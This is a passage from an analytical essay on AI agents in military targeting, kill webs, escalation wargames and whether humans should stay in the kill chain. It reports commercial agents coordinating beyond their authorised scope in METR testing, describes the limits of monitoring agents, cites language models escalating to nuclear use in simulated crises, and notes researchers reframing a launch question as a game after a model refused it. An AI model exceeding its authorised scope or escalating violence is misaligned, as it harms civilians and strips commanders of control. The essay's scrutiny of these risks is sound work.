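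She begins with four features that make such agents useful. They show initiative, since they can send a drone for more evidence and decide when to consult a person. They can also interpret conflicting reports. If a drone sees four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request suggests another number, an agent can treat the mismatch as a clue. They break a broad goal, such as keeping control of the air over a sector, into smaller goals and reorder these as events change. Finally, they have a memory that affects later judgements, so an agent might recall that a certain type of vehicle once looked a different colour in shade and accept a lower confidence level the next time.

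Each feature moves a judgement from a person to the software. In the Lavender case, officers chose the score at which a person became a target. The agent Davidovic describes could change its own threshold during an operation, and an observer might be unable to tell whether the change came from learning or from a mistake.

She argues that these judgements matter most, because much of the reason a force struck one building and not another lies in how the available data were selected and combined. Her minimum standard for human control is that human judgement must form a real part of the explanation and justification of the outcome. It is not enough that the attack required a human's click. If agents make the judgements that explain the outcome, the person at the end is approving an assessment that software has already made, and the standard is not met.

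Davidovic's analogy is a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the accused owned the right type of gun and that someone like him was near the scene, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man in good faith. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, what the officer withheld best explains the mistake. In a shorter version of the paper, Davidovic writes that "the button-press is not where the decision was made".

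### How much judgement the agent takes over

Her first premise is partly a forecast, because many of her examples describe what Lattice, Anduril's battle-management platform, might do with a language model at its centre, and she says there is no public evidence that it has one. Other companies sell agents for this kind of work. Danti says that its agents compare images, sensor data and news reports and mark what is uncertain, and that American special operations planners used them in a 2026 exercise, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform* (2026). That is a vendor's account of work with unclassified data. An article reposted on the forum SoylentNews (2026) quotes Vice Admiral Whitworth as saying that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June. If the quotation is accurate, it describes a plan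 to produce some reports without human involvement, but it does not establish that language-model agents would write them.

How much judgement an agent takes over also depends on its design. Davidovic says that a language model would have to interpret even explicit rules about consulting a human. This is true of rules written into the model's instructions, but a separate program could block any target without two independent sources, regardless of the model's output. Davidovic later recommends controls that no language model interprets. Her first premise therefore fits an agent with a broad goal and few fixed limits much better than one that must stop at certain points.

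The strike on Minab supports Davidovic's second premise, because the false database entry is a far better explanation than the final approval for why a missile hit the school. But data are only part of the explanation for most attacks. In Gaza, people chose how many civilian deaths they would accept, and in Iran, people chose to begin the war with an overwhelming assault. Davidovic accepts that high-level intentions matter too, and replies that an agent would also interpret those. That is a good reply for an order like "protect the force", but a weaker one when a commander has named the area, the type of target, the hours and the evidence required, because the agent then has much less to interpret.

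### Human analysts also filter

The best objection to her argument is that commanders have always approved pictures of the battlefield that other people had already interpreted. In the Kosovo war, analysts in California studied the images before officers in Italy saw the results. Few generals read raw intercepts. If reasoning from selected evidence does not count as judgement, commanders were not exercising judgement before AI agents existed either. The police officer in Davidovic's example is also human, and his involvement did not help the prosecutor.

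Human filters also fail in ways that an agent might prevent. Overnight, an agent with access to both the intelligence tool and the target database could have found the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school. It would have needed permission to search the tool and a reason to look for evidence against a target as well as for it.

Davidovic can answer that she objects to having no human make the judgements in this part of the chain, and that she never asked for the commander to make all of them. When a human analyst selects the evidence, a commander can ask what was left out and why, and a court can punish an officer who hid an alibi. Punishing an agent is pointless. An agent can give a fluent reason for leaving out a report, but that may not be why it left the report out. Copies of one model may also all ignore the same kind of report, whereas 200 human analysts would make different mistakes.

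This answer is convincing about responsibility but less so about accuracy. A staff could keep a record of every search an agent ran and every document it opened, which is more than most analysts could reconstruct from memory. Experiments are needed to show whether agents or analysts overlook more. The closest evidence so far comes from the test of language models on mission analysis, which had no human staff for comparison.

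Davidovic considers two other ways of keeping people involved. One is to count the judgement of the people who design and test the agent, but she argues that an agent which sets its own smaller goals and remembers past events can end up too far from anything its designers intended. The other is to have people monitor the agent as it works. She thinks only another AI system could keep up with it, so the humans would be judging whether the monitor was working properly instead of judging the evidence about a target.

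Her reply about monitoring is too sweeping. In one eight-hour shift, 21 officers could spend ten minutes on the record behind each of 1,000 proposed targets. Checking what the agent left out is much harder. Suppose it read 400 reports about a valley and passed on ten, and one of the 390 it discarded mentioned that a clinic had moved into the target building. An officer who read 20 of the discarded reports at random would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Searching all 390 for the word "clinic" would work much better, but only if the officer thought to search for that word.

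### Agents that exceed their orders

Davidovic's argument applies even to an agent that pursues its goal faithfully, because that agent would still take over the judgements she is concerned about. Disobedience is a separate danger, and the evidence for it comes from outside the armed forces. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that commercial agents had coordinated beyond their authorised scope during testing.

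The closest public evidence from the military concerns computer networks rather than targeting. US Army Cyber Command has been training agents since April 2026 for jobs such as network analysis. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that there was still a human in the loop for all of the agents' work. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that he also said none of the agents "have strayed to this point".

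The command was judging its own work, and it gave no count of tasks or definition of straying. Eubank credited a "tight framework" that limits what the agents can do, and people check their work daily. A clean record under those conditions is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the agents would behave with more freedom, and the command plans to loosen the limits step by step. Another Army project is seeking agents that can attack enemy networks and "must operate with minimal human oversight", though no working tool is known to exist, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

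### Limits outside the model

Davidovic considers a ban on such agents in data fusion and battle management unrealistic, because armed forces and companies are already building them. She wants governments to stop treating human approval as the main safeguard when it has little effect. Instead, she recommends harder testing, including deliberate attempts to make agents fail and trials with the people who will use them. She would also limit how far human judgement can be from the outcome, with the limit depending on whether that judgement is meant to make attacks safer or to keep someone responsible for them.

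Her most practical suggestion is to put some controls outside the language model. A short program could refuse to pass on any fixed target unless the file contained a recent image and the name of the person who had examined it. An agent could not override this rule by argument or decide that it did not apply. The rule would not guarantee that the person examined the image carefully, but it would have blocked the Minab file if the imagery was really seven years old.

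## Chinese kill-web research and wargames in which both sides automate

Advocates of automation often argue against limits like these by saying that China will remove humans from its kill chains whatever other countries do. That argument holds only if Chinese forces intend to attack without human approval and foreign restraint would not change their plans. There is good public evidence that Chinese researchers are working hard on kill webs, but very little about who would approve the attacks.

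### A mesh that software has to arrange

CNA (2026), an American research organisation, found that kill-chain research appears to be a priority for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Researchers with ties to the military and the national security apparatus are pursuing it intensely. CNA distinguishes kill webs from kill meshes, which have so many pathways and such varied equipment that algorithms have to work out the sequence. A mesh is more resilient than a web but may be less predictable, and DARPA's ACK involves the same trade-off.

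China could build a mesh in which an algorithm arranges each attack and a human officer decides whether to order it. But the officer might have as little time to judge each proposal as the Israeli officers who approved Lavender's names.

Research on resilience can still lead to the officer's removal from the decision, even if nobody intends it. Network studies usually represent a force as points joined by links, and use this model to find the points whose loss would do the most damage and ways to reconnect the rest. Suppose four sensors and four weapons all connect through one command post. They form 16 chains, and an enemy who destroys the post breaks all of them. If software responds by linking each sensor directly to each weapon, all 16 chains work again. By the usual measure the network has recovered completely, but it has lost the only place where a person approved attacks. To prevent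 this, designers would have to count only chains that pass through a human, and the force would need staffed spare command posts.

Published research is also a poor guide to what an army has in service. A Chinese analyst who took DARPA's account of the 2020 ACK demonstration at face value would have overestimated how soon the US Air Force could field a kill web. Chinese papers could mislead American readers in the same way, or they could omit the most advanced work because it is secret.

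The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 provides some evidence from combat. The EurAsian Times' *Chinese “Kill Web” Is Giving Sleepless Nights To American Generals* cites an article in *China Space News*, a Chinese defence industry magazine, which described the Pakistani air force's system as "Locked by A, Launched by B, and Guided by C". Michael Dahm of the Mitchell Institute thought this kill chain, which relied on Chinese equipment, may have mattered more than the quality of the fighter jets. The magazine has an interest in promoting Chinese exports. Even if its description is accurate, it shows only that three platforms shared the work of one attack, and pilots and controllers could still have made every decision.

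### What Chinese officials and officers have said

Chinese military writers expect AI to dominate future wars. The military author Chai Shan called future air warfare "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized" in a September 2025 article in the PLA's newspaper, according to The Washington Times. "Intelligentized" is the Chinese military's term for warfare built around AI. A US Air Force think tank that translated the article thought it had official backing. At a Beijing defence forum in 2018, Zeng Yi, an executive at the Chinese arms maker Norinco, predicted battlefields without human fighters and said lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025, though his forecast is not evidence of PLA policy.

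Diplomatic statements are more cautious but still allow a lot of automation. In 2018 Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but their definition excluded any weapon that a human could still switch off. In November 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation does not cover the conventional missiles and drones that most kill webs connect.

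China's political system provides reasons both for and against removing humans, so it is not enough on its own to predict what the PLA will do. The Communist Party insists on its command of the army, and a weapon that starts an attack by itself could drag the leadership into a war it had not chosen. But Xi has dismissed many senior commanders, and a leadership that distrusts its officers might prefer software that carries out orders exactly.

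### "Whatever others do"

The second claim, that foreign restraint makes no difference, is about how each side responds to the other. Here are invented scores for how good each outcome is for one country:

| | Rival keeps humans | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans | 4 | 1 |
| Automate | 3 | 2 |

With these scores, a country does best by matching its rival's choice, so its decision depends on what it expects the rival to do. If it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to automate, automating has the higher average score. Two countries that would both prefer to keep humans can therefore both end up automating because each expected the other to. For the advocates' claim to hold, the 3 would have to be above 4, so that China gained by automating even against a rival that kept its humans.

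Nobody has shown which set of scores matches Chinese thinking. Chinese planners can also find reasons to expect American automation. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to defend Taiwan because jamming could make it impossible to communicate with the weapons. It also describes the Replicator programme, which the Pentagon launched in August 2023 to deploy thousands of cheap autonomous systems. The jamming argument is better than the claim about Chinese intentions, because Chinese forces can cut an American drone's link even if they keep a human in all their own kill chains.

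Even proof that China had removed humans from its kill chains would justify only some kinds of automation in other militaries. A ship under attack by a fast autonomous swarm needs fast defences, but that is no reason to spend less time checking whether a building in a target database is a school.

### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a wargame in which all sides had autonomous systems. China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance its power. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if forces made decisions that quickly.

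In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Wong recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team had imagined a conflict in which robots destroyed one another and nobody cared. Instead, the fighting spread until people died, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. Giving systems more autonomy can work as a threat because it is dangerous. An opponent may doubt that a president will order a strike, but will worry more about a machine that no longer needs the order. According to Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggest that automation can make even nuclear threats more credible for this reason. But the opponent can't see a software setting and may not believe an announcement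 about it, and a leader who has handed over control may be unable to take it back in time.

Wong and her colleagues concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. For example, a captain who wants to avoid a fight might stop his ship and switch off its targeting radar. An opposing officer might recognise the gesture, but software that ranks targets by how easy they are to hit would move the ship up its list.

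RAND calls the study exploratory, and it rests on one game. People played it, so the machines behaved as the designers and players assumed they would. Games about small battles have the same limit. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) added fully autonomous vehicles to a commercial tabletop game by changing its rules and combat statistics, so the vehicles' performance depended on the new statistics. Repeated games with a comparison group can at least help separate the effects of different causes. The crisis games behind CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, held in early 2023, used this design with experienced players who had different amounts of information about the extent of a rival's AI adoption.

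### How two firing rules interact

The firing rules determine whether an automated exchange of attacks grows, but faster responses let it go further before anyone can stop it. Suppose two forces have software that responds to every attack, and each response takes 20 seconds, the time the US Army claimed at Yuma. If a government needs 15 minutes to get its leaders on the telephone, there will have been 45 responses by the time they join the call. If each response is 10 per cent larger than the one before, the last is about 73 times the size of the original attack. If each is 10 per cent smaller, the last is less than 1 per cent of it.

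Neither side can guarantee a safe result by writing a cautious rule. If one force responds with 10 per cent less violence than it received and the other with 20 per cent more, each pair of responses multiplies the violence by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and after 22 pairs it has grown more than fivefold. Two forces that both try to respond equally will also escalate if each counts its own losses more fully than the enemy's.

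Real exchanges would be slower, because aircraft and shells take time to arrive and both sides would run short of weapons. That delay gives people a chance to intervene if they still have the power to do so. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due because it would have killed about 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Software with a standing order to hit any battery that fired would have carried out the strike.

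### Language models in nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London let language models make the decisions on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

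Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Payne gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of appearances:

| | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from simulated accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, though GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions. The first column may overstate how often models used tactical weapons, because Payne's scale ranks strategic threats above tactical use. A model that went straight to a strategic threat could have been counted as crossing the tactical threshold without firing anything.

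Time limits coincided with much more aggression. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

The failed predictions matter most for automated forces that face each other. In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted from this pattern that the next turn would bring a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear attack, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Military software that learns an opponent's behavior in peacetime could make the same mistake if the opponent's software has different instructions for a crisis or has just been updated.

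### Disputed causes of the escalation

Earlier studies also found that models were aggressive. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in a simulated 14-day crisis, and all were prone to sudden escalation. The worst was the only one not trained on human feedback, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that included an accident with an AI weapon. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

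A Taiwan Strait game at George Mason University had the opposite result. In NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the human team repeatedly escalated and signalled that it would confront China directly, while the AI team played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. One game can't outweigh the other studies, but it is evidence against the idea that language models escalate in every setting.

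*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that AI players may escalate because of how the wargames are designed. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The analysts then ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

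Each version was run only a few times, and League and Dawson say they cannot tell whether the first two stayed peaceful because of the lack of fixed aims or the free choice of moves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' training texts, which contain much more about deterrence and coercion than about de-escalation. A few hundred runs of one model, with aims and move lists varied separately, could help decide between these explanations, but would not show how other models behave.

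If fixed aims turn out to be the cause, that would be little comfort to armed forces, because military software always has an aim. An order to a battle-management agent is more like "Settle the dispute on your terms" than an invitation to set its own goals.

Small changes in wording may also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same final decision after nine fixed rounds of escalation and varied only the language of the prompt. The full title implies that models were less likely to recommend a strike when asked in Japanese. Some models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, so the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Models may behave differently when they believe the missiles are real.

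These experiments are weak evidence about kill webs. A program like FIRESTORM pairs weapons with targets and cannot surrender or threaten a city. The models in the experiments chose national strategy from written descriptions, without radar tracks, ammunition limits or a commander who could refuse the plan. The results apply more directly to agents that advise a headquarters on what to do next, especially if the staff is too rushed to question the advice.

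### When faster information calms a crisis

Faster and clearer information could also prevent escalation. In a 2018 RAND paper, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn considered the possibility that AI could reduce distrust between nuclear powers and make war less likely, Gizmodo reported. They said the powers would first need to find a stable arrangement suited to the new technology. Many of the experts they consulted worried that an enemy could hack an AI system, corrupt its training data or feed it false inputs.

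The argument that automation can prevent escalation is strongest for cases of mistaken identity. A force that recognises an airliner or a straying patrol aircraft has no reason to fire the first shot. Faster software can also give people more time to decide. If it confirms a launcher's position in two minutes instead of twelve, a commander with half an hour to act gains ten minutes to telephone a superior or wait for a second sensor. The gain disappears if headquarters responds by demanding a decision in five minutes. A resilient kill web can also reduce the incentive to shoot first, because the force can keep fighting after losing a command post.

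Better information about an enemy's weapons can have the opposite effect. Suppose a country relies on 20 mobile missiles to deter an attack. If its rival can find and destroy half of them, ten survive to retaliate. If the rival's network improves enough to destroy 95 per cent, only one survives on average. The country then has a strong reason to launch early in a crisis, or to let software launch when it detects an attack, even if the rival built the network purely for defence.

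Information that an attack was a mistake may do the most to stop an exchange, but only the side that made the mistake has it. In Payne's games, when an accident made a model's attack more violent, that model had information about the accident, while its opponent had information only about the attack. A real force in that position would need to find out within minutes which program had fired and why, then convince an enemy under attack. Nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon still hadn't published its account of it.

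## Whether humans should be replaced: Hill and Gerras's argument and its critics

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue that people will fail as supervisors of fast kill chains even in an army that wants to keep them. Their case for removing humans, first published on 12 September 2024 in War Room, the college's online journal (Hill and Gerras 2024), does not depend on what China does. Most of their critics accept that people are slow but doubt that software can take over what people contribute.

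### Three steps to an illusion of control

American policy is based on the assumption that people and machines each have abilities the other lacks, and that a team of both will therefore do better than either alone. Hill and Gerras reject this inference. Even if people judge better than software when they have time, they may judge badly inside a system that runs at machine speed.

More sensors, large numbers of autonomous vehicles and closely linked operations require people to make more decisions, and harder ones, with less time for each. A late decision also makes later ones worse, because the situation has changed by the time anyone acts on them.

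Decisions then pile up for the people who have to make them. Hill and Gerras compare this to an episode of the American sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. Officers who cannot slow the flow of decisions get tired and decide badly, late or not at all.

Finally, people improvise. Lucy hides chocolates in her hat, and her supervisor, who sees none left unwrapped, orders the belt to go faster. An overloaded officer might approve targets in packages instead of one by one. If he approved 1,000 targets in 25 packages of 40 and spent half an hour on each package, he would work for twelve and a half hours and spend an average of 45 seconds on each target. He might also defer to the machine, as the officer who approved Lavender's names did. Or he might change the software's settings without permission, perhaps to show summaries instead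 of details or to let the program handle more cases alone. That would clear his queue but could disrupt people elsewhere who relied on the old settings.

Hill and Gerras conclude that such coping will at best "maintain an illusion of human control" while machines are really in control. They think systems that make lethal decisions without human intervention are "probably inevitable", and say they take no pleasure in it.

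Hill and Gerras are more confident than their evidence warrants. They cite psychological theory, the Lavender testimony and a comedy, but no experiment on overloaded officers. The Patriot shoot-downs partly support their argument. A change of settings, putting the launchers on standby, may have contributed to the second accident, but commanders had ordered it. Patriot crews also lost their skills because they had too little to do, which the conveyor-belt analogy does not explain.

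### A thousand targets in a day

If software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about as many as American forces struck on the first day of the Iran war, reviewing them for 30 minutes each takes 500 hours. Keeping up requires about 21 reviewers at any moment, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the whole list in less than six hours.

Sixty-three reviewers is a small number for an army. The cell that reportedly used Maven to do the work of 2,000 people had about 20, so adding 63 would bring it to about 83, less than a twentieth of 2,000. Skilled targeting staff are hard to find, but at this volume 20-second approvals result mainly from a command's staffing choices.

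Dan Summers calculates in War on the Rocks that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure is the average interval between strikes, and it limits review time only if one person has to approve every target. With 21 reviewers working in parallel, each would have about half an hour per target.

Uneven arrivals are a bigger problem. If 200 of the 1,000 targets come in during the first hour, 21 reviewers can clear only 42 in that time. The last target in the queue waits almost four hours, and the backlog lasts most of the day. Preventing the backlog would take about 100 reviewers, many of whom would have little to do later.

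There is also a limit to how much adding people can shorten a single review. The truck-mounted launcher from the first section would be driving away by the time a 30-minute review ended. Three people might finish in ten minutes if one checked the image, one looked for civilians and one applied the rules. But no number of reviewers could do a useful check in the few seconds that missile defence sometimes allows.

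Slowing down helps when the attacker controls the timing. If 900 of the 1,000 targets are buildings or other fixed sites, six analysts could review them in ten working days before the war and check each against a new image shortly before the strike. That would leave only 100 moving targets for the first day, which two or three reviewers at a time could handle if the targets arrived evenly.

Hill and Gerras answer this with an argument about speed. War Room presents a podcast with them under the line "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose." They are writing about high-intensity war, where the enemy helps set the pace, and their argument is convincing for missile defence.

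It fits Hill and Gerras's main example poorly. They quote an Israeli officer who said the targets never ended and another 36,000 were waiting. Those targets were waiting because the army had chosen the score at which a person became a target, and it could have raised that score. In Gaza, and at the start of the Iran war, the attackers' commanders controlled the pace of targeting.

### Whether software would decide better

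Even if humans badly slow a kill chain, that does not justify replacing them with software that makes worse decisions. Hill and Gerras's first essay, *Meat Versus Machines*, published in War Room, disputes the belief that intuition gives people a permanent advantage. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters quickly recognise a familiar kind of fire and choose a workable response, but Paul Meehl, another psychologist, found that simple statistical formulas predicted at least as well as clinical experts.

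According to Daniel Kahneman, experts develop reliable intuition when their surroundings are predictable, they practice often, and they get quick, clear feedback. All of these conditions are rare in war. Officers who make fatal mistakes may not live to learn from them, but software, Hill and Gerras add, can survive its mistakes.

But software can learn from its mistakes only if they are recorded as mistakes. If the military was wrong to reject a survivor's claim that its 2019 strike in Syria hit civilians, a program trained on its records would learn to treat the strike as correct. Formulas beat experts in Meehl's comparisons because researchers knew how the cases had turned out, and armies often don't know that about their strikes.

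Hill and Gerras also suggest that software designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than an officer advised by software. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people saw job applicants as less human when told that an algorithm had selected them. Officers might similarly give less thought to the people on a target list made by a machine, though nobody has shown that the effect found in hiring also occurs in war.

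In their third essay, Hill and Gerras (2024) reasonably propose that military AI should have to beat the best human experts in realistic simulations of complex, uncertain battles. The DASH experiments were a small step toward such a test, though the comparison was on unequal terms. Yet in the same essay, Hill and Gerras call it inevitable that AI will surpass human decision-making in war, and say that reaching the opposite conclusion would probably take decades and hundreds of billions of dollars.

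That attitude is defensible for a research programme, because pessimism could stop useful work too early, but it is a poor basis for deciding what a system should be allowed to do next year. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." No published test has compared people, software and the two together in a way that would support so general a claim.

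### Cheap predictions and scarce judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay expect automation to make people more important. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under the trees is a launcher. Judgement means deciding what different outcomes are worth, such as how much danger to a nearby farmhouse is acceptable in order to destroy the launcher.

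When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter. In the same way, Goldfarb and Lindsay argue, organisations that get cheap predictions will make more of them, and someone must decide what matters in each case. The exception is judgement that people can define beforehand, because one decision can then cover many cases. They sort military tasks accordingly:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
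| Clearly defined judgement | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

A task can move from one box to another without anyone noticing. Shooting down a ballistic missile belongs near the top left because the goal is clear and radar supplies good data. When a friendly jet's transponder failed in 2003, the same task moved to the top right, where the goal is clear but the data is bad. The strike on Minab belongs there too, because destroying a naval facility was a clear goal but the database entry was false.

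An enemy will also try to move tasks out of the top left. If software becomes good at finding launchers in woods, the enemy can hide them somewhere else, corrupt the data or spread disinformation that divides an alliance over what its forces should attack. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect longer and less decisive wars. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), stresses that war may lack both the good data and the clear judgement that AI needs to be useful.

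Hill and Gerras could still be right. If 1,000 predictions require 1,000 judgements, human judgement becomes more valuable partly because it is scarce, and that scarcity could create the bottleneck they describe. Goldfarb and Lindsay want junior staff who understand politics, can tell whether data are reliable and can reprogram systems when something unexpected happens. They give armies a good reason to train such people but don't show that there will be enough of them.

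Their division is also less tidy for language-model agents, which, on Davidovic's argument, supply much of the judgement before a human sees the result.

### Why tactical automation does not stay tactical

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, builds on the orienting step in Boyd's loop. Orientation is the background of experience, culture and changing circumstances that a person uses to make sense of what he sees. Johnson argues that software lacks this background. It finds patterns in past data, whereas an enemy reacts and changes the rules. No dataset can establish which national interests are worth soldiers' lives or when a state should seek peace.

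People also struggle with the unpredictability of war, so it does not by itself show that they make better decisions than machines. Johnson cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rejected a computer's false warning of a missile attack. By one account, the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode a computer that was right. Such cases show that human judgement can prevent or cause a disaster, but not which happens more often.

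Johnson's second claim has better support. He argues that restricting AI to tactical decisions will not contain its strategic effects, because tactical decisions often have strategic consequences. The Minab strike was one of about a thousand that day, and it led to a war-crime accusation from a UN mission.

He also foresaw some of the behaviour that Hill and Gerras later described. He wrote that junior leaders under pressure to act fast might modify algorithms without permission and end up working against their own government's aims. Like Simonetti and Tripodi, he thought that distant generals might take over decisions from the unit on the spot, and added that junior officers would then lack practice in deciding for themselves.

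Hill and Gerras and Johnson have similar fears about human behaviour, but Johnson concludes that people should be more involved, while Hill and Gerras conclude that machine control is coming. They disagree mainly about which danger is greater. Johnson worries about fast actions that damage a country's political aims, and Hill and Gerras worry about losing a battle through delay. The greater danger depends on the situation, since delay is worse for a ship under missile attack and a fast mistake is worse when a headquarters is working through a list of buildings.

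### Redesigning oversight

Summers agrees with Hill and Gerras that armies cannot keep their present form of oversight and also use AI at full speed. He wants governments to redesign oversight and, before they fully integrate the systems, to agree on which judgements humans must still make.

Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law ("could we"), and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise ("should we"). In Summers's example, intelligence has found an enemy commander in a compound near an important cultural site. A strike would be lawful, but the commander is in contact with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. He is also about to leave for an unknown destination. Summers thinks no algorithm can settle whether to strike.

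Perhaps 20 of 1,000 proposals would raise such a problem. If staff knew which 20, spending two hours on each would take only 40 hours. Software could help sort the proposals, but the few people who knew about secret talks would probably not enter them in a targeting system, so one of those people would have to see the list.

Summers also proposes using AI as a "red team", a group that attacks its own side's plans to expose weaknesses. The software would test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. If it flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 targets, people would have 50 to examine, which would take 25 hours of work at half an hour each.

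The other 950 would go through because the software had raised no alarm. Before the strike on Minab, some Centcom staff reportedly relied on the absence of warnings from Maven in the same way. A second program that reads the same false database entry will miss the same school, so the red team needs its own sources. People should also check some of the targets it has cleared. If ten of the 950 were wrong, a random check of 100 would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. Summers admits that examining a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves, and he insists that investigators be able to trace its decisions afterwards.

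### Machines that direct soldiers

Most proposals for human-machine teams put a person in charge of machines. The defence analyst Paul Scharre calls this "centaur warfighting", after the creature with a human head and a horse's body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) instead expect teams in which AI controls, supervises or commands humans. They name these teams after the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body.

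Their reason, according to Monash University's *Cyborg soldiers of the future*, is that AI is better at the mental work of fighting than robots are at copying the human body. Software may be able to decide which house a squad should search long before a robot can climb the stairs and search it. An army that wants to win might therefore automate the work of officers before that of privates.

Project Convergence came closer to this than it may appear, since without the operator who approved FIRESTORM's choices, the gun crew would have taken its orders from software. In Ukraine, by contrast, people have used the centaur arrangement, steering ground robots into attacks that infantry would otherwise have made. This weakens the forecast but does not refute it, because these robots still do only part of what infantry can do.

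A soldier under such a system could lose a human superior who can explain an order and who has to answer for his death. If software orders him to hold a bridge, he may be unable to tell whether the order sacrifices his squad to save another or results from a misread map. Zweibelson (2023) considers a more complete change, in which advanced AI sidelines both human decision-makers and human operators.

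### Whether machines could obey the law

The law of war's rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Software can help estimate how many people are in a building, but lives and military advantage have no common unit. Two expected civilian deaths might be acceptable in an attack on a missile launcher that is about to fire on a city, but excessive if the launcher has no missiles left.

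A programmer could assign values to launchers and lives in advance, but would have to do so without knowing the circumstances of each strike. The reported Israeli allowance of civilian deaths for each junior militant was a rule of this kind. It could be applied quickly and consistently, but it did not depend on what killing a particular man would achieve. The objection therefore applies to rigid human rules as well as to software.

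*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues more broadly that ethical conduct in war requires judgement as well as technical compliance with rules. It also warns that an officer who refuses to use a system because he wants to keep his conscience clear may allow deaths that the system would have prevented.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it does not need to shoot first to protect itself. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that would break its programmed rules. He expected robots' conduct to be imperfect but better than that of human soldiers, some of whom commit war crimes.

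Arkin's comparison is fair, and critics who measure machines against an ideal soldier avoid it. But part of the benefit he describes comes from taking the soldier out of danger, and an army can do that while leaving the decision to a person. Someone steering a ground robot from a bunker can also safely wait to see whether a figure in a doorway is armed. The operator might still act out of anger, so that part of Arkin's case remains.

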